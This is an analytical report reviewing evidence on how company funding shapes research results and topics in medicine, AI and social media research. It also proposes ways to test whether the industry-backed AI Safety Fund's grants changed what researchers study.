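Beyond the cases of the Health Effects Institute and the Council for Tobacco Research, researchers have compared company-funded work with other work across hundreds or thousands of studies, mostly in medicine and more recently in computing. They have good evidence that company funding is associated with results that favor the company, and decent evidence that it is associated with certain topics. They have much weaker evidence that it leads researchers to study topics they would not have chosen otherwise.

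### Sponsors and results in medicine

Cochrane's *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a 2017 review by Andreas Lundh and colleagues, combines 75 papers that compared company-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with studies that had other sponsors. Those papers cover more than 8,000 trials, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*. Company-sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely to find that the sponsor's product worked (95 per cent confidence interval 1.17 to 1.37) and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion. If half of the other studies found that a product worked, about 64 per cent of the sponsored ones would.

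Lundh and colleagues found no difference between sponsored and other studies in how well researchers randomised patients or followed them up. Sponsored studies more often had satisfactory blinding, but their conclusions agreed with their results less often. The reviewers infer a bias that the standard checklists miss. They rate the evidence on whether products worked as moderate in quality and the evidence on conclusions as low. Their search ended in 2015.

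*Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy* (Oostrom, 2024) compared trials of the same psychiatric drugs under different sponsors and found that a drug looked substantially more effective when its maker paid for the trial. If companies pay only for trials of drugs they expect to work, their trials will look better without any bias, but comparing trials of the same drug avoids this problem. ScienceBlog reports one example, in which the antidepressant Effexor beat Prozac in 12 of the 14 trials that Effexor's maker, Wyeth, funded alone, but in only one of the three trials with other funding. Three trials are too few to prove much, but Oostrom's estimate also draws on other drugs.

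Differences in dose, trial length and patients explained little of the gap. Publication bias, the tendency to leave unwelcome results unpublished, explained more of it, and Oostrom suggests that registering trials in advance may overcome this bias. Oostrom's study comes close to showing cause and effect. Its findings also support the Health Effects Institute's rule of publishing every result and Active Site's decision to register the main outcome of its trial of AI help for novices.

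### Sponsors and topics in medicine

Alice Fabbri and colleagues reviewed 36 articles on how company sponsorship relates to research agendas in industries from tobacco to mining. According to the University of Sydney's *Why industry influence on research agendas must be addressed* (2018), 19 of the articles showed that companies tend to favour research on things they can sell. Drug and device makers fund research on products that could bring in high income. Food companies fund research on single nutrients more than on whole diets, because they can add a nutrient to a product and advertise it.

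Seven articles used companies' internal documents and found that companies had deliberate strategies, such as promoting research that would protect them from lawsuits. The other ten asked researchers about their experiences. Company funding was associated with a shift towards applied work with commercial uses. Researchers disagreed about whether companies should shape the research agenda, and those who accepted company money tended to be more in favour.

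Comparing research topics cannot show whether any researcher changed topics. Internal documents show what a company wanted, but the company may not have got all of it. Interviews can miss outside influences on researchers' agendas because, as *Whose shoulders is health research standing on* points out, researchers may not notice those influences themselves.

Specialists also disagree about how settled the matter is. *Whose shoulders is health research standing on* cites studies that found a skew in university research and others that found no significant one, but Barbour, Rousseau and colleagues write that company funding has consistently biased research agendas as well as results. The two positions may be closer than they look, since few people would dispute that companies fund topics that suit them. It is less clear how much companies also influence the topics of other research.

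Poor records make it harder to study how company money affects the choice of research questions. In a review of research funded by food companies, only Coca-Cola and Mars's cocoa research centre gave enough detail to analyse. More than 40 per cent of that research concerned physical activity, as Coca-Cola's critics would expect.

### Company ties in computing

*The Grey Hoodie Project*, by Mohamed and Moustafa Abdalla, was an early attempt to count how many AI academics had received company money. The Abdallas looked up 267 computer science professors at MIT, Stanford, Berkeley and the University of Toronto, and found funding information for 149. Of these, 77 (52 per cent) had at some point received a grant or award from a large technology company. Because the funding of the other 118 is unknown, the share among all 267 could be between 29 and 73 per cent.

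The Abdallas were most worried about research on AI ethics. Of the 33 professors who had published on it and whose funding was known, 19 (58 per cent) had received company money. The share among AI professors in general was the same (48 of 83), so these figures don't suggest that companies singled out ethicists. The Abdallas did not compare what funded and unfunded professors studied, and their figures are more than six years old.

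*Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024* (Bosten and Kleinberg, 2025) examined 58,687 papers on language processing, the branch of AI that produced today's chatbots. It found that 27.65 per cent overall had at least one author employed by a company, rising to more than one in three in 2024. Nine in ten of the papers with a company author also had an author from outside industry. The field's main association did not require authors to declare conflicts of interest, so readers had to work them out from the affiliations.

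*Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (Gnewuch and Ruas, 2025) used the funding acknowledgments in 49,811 papers from ten leading AI conferences, since having a company employee as an author is not the same as receiving a grant. About 10 per cent acknowledged company funding and 51 per cent acknowledged only public or nonprofit funding. The company-funded papers had a median of 86 citations, against 44 for papers with other funding and 10 for papers with none.

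This is weaker evidence of influence than it first appears. The correlation between type of funding and number of citations was 0.133, so funding accounts for just under 2 per cent of the variation, not the 13.3 per cent that Gnewuch and Ruas report. They also call company-funded research insular because it favours citing other company-funded work, but by their own measure publicly funded and unfunded papers favoured their own kind even more. The differences in subject were small too. Ten fields received 77 per cent of the citations in company-funded papers, 75 per cent in papers with other funding, and 72 per cent in unfunded papers.

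### Undisclosed ties in social media research

*Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* has the best evidence on disclosure. It covers 295 articles in *Science*, *Nature*, *PNAS* and four related journals. The researchers searched public records for recent funding, employment or joint work linking any author to Meta, Google, Microsoft or X. They found such ties for 49 per cent of the articles, but readers could have identified a tie from the article itself in only 20 per cent. Of the 227 articles whose authors declared no competing interests, 42 per cent had ties that the journals' rules seemed to cover.

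The definition is broad enough that a single paper written with a Google employee three years earlier could count, even if the new article was about Facebook. But the search probably missed a lot. The researchers checked journal editors' CVs and found that only 14 per cent of the years in which a company had funded an editor showed up in public data.

Only 21 per cent of the 1,210 authors had company ties, and the top tenth of authors accounted for 79 per cent of all the years of company funding and collaboration. Authors with six or more articles in these journals almost always had a tie. Some authors with ties also judged other researchers' work as editors, and editors with recent company ties handled about a third of the articles that had an academic editor.

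Company ties were unusually common in research on why people share misinformation and unusually rare in research on how platforms work. One would expect this if companies preferred studying their users' choices to studying their own products. But research on mental health, which could embarrass the companies at least as much, had about the average share of ties. The researchers say they cannot tell whether the money changed anyone's priorities or went to people whose priorities already suited the companies.

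These critics also disclose their own ties, including one to a research centre that has received Microsoft money. Such ties are common in the field, and even critics have trouble avoiding them.

### What company and university researchers study in AI safety

The closest evidence on AI safety topics comes from Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025). *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* covers 9,439 generative AI papers published between January 2020 and March 2025 by five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six American universities. It classes 1,178 of them as safety and reliability research. Company researchers concentrated on testing models and making them behave as intended, mostly before release, while research on ethics and bias came mainly from universities.

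Strauss and colleagues then searched all the papers for high-risk uses and for problems that appear once a product is in use. Only 4 per cent of company papers and 6 per cent of university papers dealt with these topics. The table breaks down the researchers' counts, which divide credit for joint papers among the institutions involved.

| Subject | Share of company papers | Share of university papers |
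|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 0.6% | 1.5% |
| Misinformation | 0.5% | 1.5% |
| Finance | 0.6% | 1.0% |
| Factual and coding errors | 1.6% | 0.8% |
| Persuasion, flattery and addiction | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| Audits and disclosure | 0.5% | 0.4% |
| Advertising and hiring | 0.3% | 0.4% |
| Copyright | 0.1% | 0.1% |

Strauss and colleagues argue that commercial incentives shape what the companies study. The figures for medicine and misinformation are consistent with that, but others are not. Company researchers devoted about the same share of their papers to persuasion, addiction and outside audits as university researchers did, although these are subjects a company might find awkward. The share they devoted to factual and coding errors was twice that of university researchers, perhaps because customers complain about such errors.

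These measures are rough because the search relied on keywords in titles and abstracts, some counts are in single figures, and companies may have done research they never published. The study also sorts papers by the authors' employers, not by who funded the work, so a university paper that OpenAI funded would count as a university paper. It is useful evidence of what companies choose to study themselves, but weaker evidence of how their grants affect other people's research.

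### Why the cause is hard to show

None of these studies follows people who applied for AI safety grants, so none can distinguish between researchers changing direction and companies funding people whose work already suits them. Bak-Coleman and colleagues call the second process industrial selection.

The best evidence on how strongly funding influences scientists' choice of topics comes from public funding. In *The Elasticity of Science*, Myers (2020) studied how scientists responded when the US National Institutes of Health invited proposals on particular topics, and found that it took a substantial amount of money to persuade them to work on even slightly different topics. According to the American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions*, scientists responded much more to calls close to their existing work.

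An earlier draft, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018), estimated that a small change of direction (one standard deviation) would take about four times the usual funding, or an extra $1 million a year. The average grant in the AI Safety Fund's second round was about $473,000, for a year at most. If AI researchers respond to grants much as medical scientists do, the fund mostly attracted people who were already working on similar problems.

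AI safety researchers may differ from medical scientists in how easily they can change subject. A virologist who does so may need new equipment, new permits and years of practice, while someone who tests AI models for cyberattack skills could start testing them for persuasion within weeks. A smaller grant might therefore lead AI researchers to make a bigger change of subject, at least if they work only on computers. The estimate is a reason to expect selection to matter a lot, but it doesn't rule out that grants also change what researchers study.

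The companies' control of data and models also makes the effect of their money harder to measure. If a researcher changes subject after a company gives her both a grant and data, it is hard to separate the effect of the grant from that of the data. A researcher with no grant may also choose a subject because it is the only one she can get data for, so she is a poor comparison for those with company money.

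People also move between companies and universities. Gnewuch and Ruas cite an estimate that a quarter of AI researchers at five leading institutions moved to industry. A doctoral student who hopes for a job at Anthropic may pick a subject the company cares about even if it gives the student no money. Comparing students with and without company grants would not detect this influence, because it affects both groups.

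Bosten and Kleinberg suggest comparing researchers' publications before and after they join a company. This would be better than looking at a single point in time because it compares each researcher's work with her own earlier work. But people often change jobs because their interests have already changed, so the new subject could be the reason for the move rather than a result of it.

### A test for the AI Safety Fund

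The fund's second round offers a better comparison. It drew more than 100 proposals, of which 11 were funded. If reviewers scored the proposals, those just above and just below the funding cutoff should have been of similar quality, with small differences in reviewers' opinions deciding which were funded. Researchers could compare what applicants in these two groups worked on in the three years before and after the decision. Economists call this a regression discontinuity design. If the funded applicants changed research topics and those who narrowly missed out did not, the grant would be the most likely reason.

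Researchers comparing funded and rejected applicants would need every proposal, the reviewers' scores, the funding cutoff for each of the three calls, and a record of any cases where the Forum departed from the ranking. They would also need each applicant's publications, other grants, company jobs and special access to models. People who don't know which applicants won should sort the publications by topic, and the researchers should register their method beforehand. The Forum or Meridian Prime probably has the proposals, but it is unclear whether reviewers gave numerical scores. The first round can't be used because it had no open competition and therefore no rejected applicants.

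A biosecurity grant will obviously lead to more biosecurity papers during the grant, so researchers would learn more by looking at the winners' other work and at what they do after the money runs out. They could check whether winners stop studying how companies behave or harm to ordinary users, and whether winners publish less criticism of the donors than near-winners do.

Even then, any funder's money might have the same effect. To isolate the effect of company money, the team would need the same records from a philanthropic programme that funds work on similar topics, such as Coefficient Giving's.

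The biggest problem is the small sample. With 11 winners and 11 near-winners, the study would have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference only if it was at least about 1.25 standard deviations, which is very large. If the share of a researcher's work on a given subject typically rises or falls by 20 percentage points over such a period, the study could reliably detect only a gap of about 25 points or more between the groups. Detecting a moderate difference of half a standard deviation would take about 64 people in each group, or roughly six rounds the size of the second.

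The real numbers would be worse, because the best of the 11 proposals were presumably well above the cutoff. Some near-winners may have found funding elsewhere, since Meridian Prime offered to pass strong proposals on to other philanthropists. That would make the two groups more alike and hide part of the effect. Several funders could pool their records for a larger sample, though they would have to agree on how to protect rejected applicants' privacy.

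A lottery would give a cleaner comparison. In any future open round, the Forum could fund the clearly best proposals, reject the clearly weak ones, and draw lots among the rest, so that only chance would separate winners from losers in that middle group. The fund would lose very little by doing this, because reviewers have trouble ranking such proposals anyway, but it would take several rounds to get a useful answer.

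Neither method would capture how the calls for proposals influenced researchers. All applicants, including those the fund rejected, had already written proposals to suit it. A researcher who gave up a study of AI and employment to write a cybersecurity proposal would have changed topics before anyone scored the proposal. To detect such changes, the team would have to compare applicants with similar researchers who never applied, and the two groups would probably differ in other ways.

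### The case for directed money

If the test did show that the fund had changed what researchers study, that could be a success. The donors wanted more tests of dangerous capabilities, and if too few researchers were doing such work, the grants were meant to bring more of them into it. This influence does harm only if it draws researchers away from more important questions or leaves awkward ones unstudied.

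Myers gives this defence some empirical support. He found that the extra cost of directing research may be more than offset because targeted grants attract more productive scientists. His evidence concerns a public agency, which has less reason than a company to steer research away from awkward subjects. Still, it is a good reason to doubt that scientists always do better work when they choose their own topics.

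University researchers do not automatically study the topics that companies neglect. In the papers that Strauss and colleagues collected, safety and reliability made up about 16 per cent of company research and 12 per cent of university research. Universities gave more attention to medicine and misinformation, but 94 per cent of their papers also covered none of the high-risk uses in the table. Academic fashion and the difficulty of getting data on real users probably explain some of that neglect, and removing company grants would not change either of them.

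Grantees such as SecureBio and FAR.AI also receive money from philanthropists, and a researcher with several funders can risk displeasing one of them. Donors also differ in their views. The Patrick J. McGovern Foundation helped pay for both the AI Safety Fund and the study by Strauss and colleagues, which is highly critical of the companies' research priorities.

Having other funders protects grantees less if those funders want the same research. Strauss and colleagues attribute the focus on testing before release partly to concern about existential risk (threats to humanity's survival), and not only to commercial motives. Philanthropists with that concern may fund much the same topics as the companies do. A grantee could then have three independent funders and still find that none would pay for a study of addictive chatbots. A second funder therefore helps more with publishing unwelcome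 results than with choosing topics.

### What applies to a pooled fund

Most of the medical evidence on results concerns companies that pay for trials of their own products, often against a rival's, as when Wyeth wanted Effexor to beat Prozac. The AI Safety Fund's donors share an interest in making AI models in general look safe, but because they compete with one another, they have no common interest in making Anthropic's model look safer than Google's.

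*Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* (Siena and colleagues, 2023) is one of the few studies to compare trials funded by industry alone with trials that also had other funding. Of 303 heavily cited trials funded by industry alone, 92 per cent favoured the sponsor's treatment, compared with 80 per cent of 106 trials with mixed funding. Trials that attract other funders may also differ in ways that affect the outcome, and heavily cited trials are an unusual sample, since doctors are more likely to notice a treatment that works.

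Those trials with mixed funding are only a rough guide to the fund. It has philanthropic donors as well as companies, but its managers now answer only to the companies. Mixed funding probably offers less protection when the non-company donors have no say in choosing or reviewing the work.

The evidence on research topics applies more directly to the AI Safety Fund. Companies that compete for customers can still prefer the same research questions, as the cigarette makers did, and pooling their money in a single budget could strengthen that preference. The concentration of company ties among a few social media researchers is also relevant, because two organisations received grants from the fund in both rounds.

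Pooling makes disclosure worse in one respect, because it can make company money look like nonprofit money. Gnewuch and Ruas classed a funder as industry only if it was neither public nor nonprofit. Because the Meridian Institute was a nonprofit and the Forum is one, a paper that thanked either of them, or the fund, would probably have been counted as having no company money. The Forum could prevent this by requiring grantees to name the fund's corporate donors in every paper.
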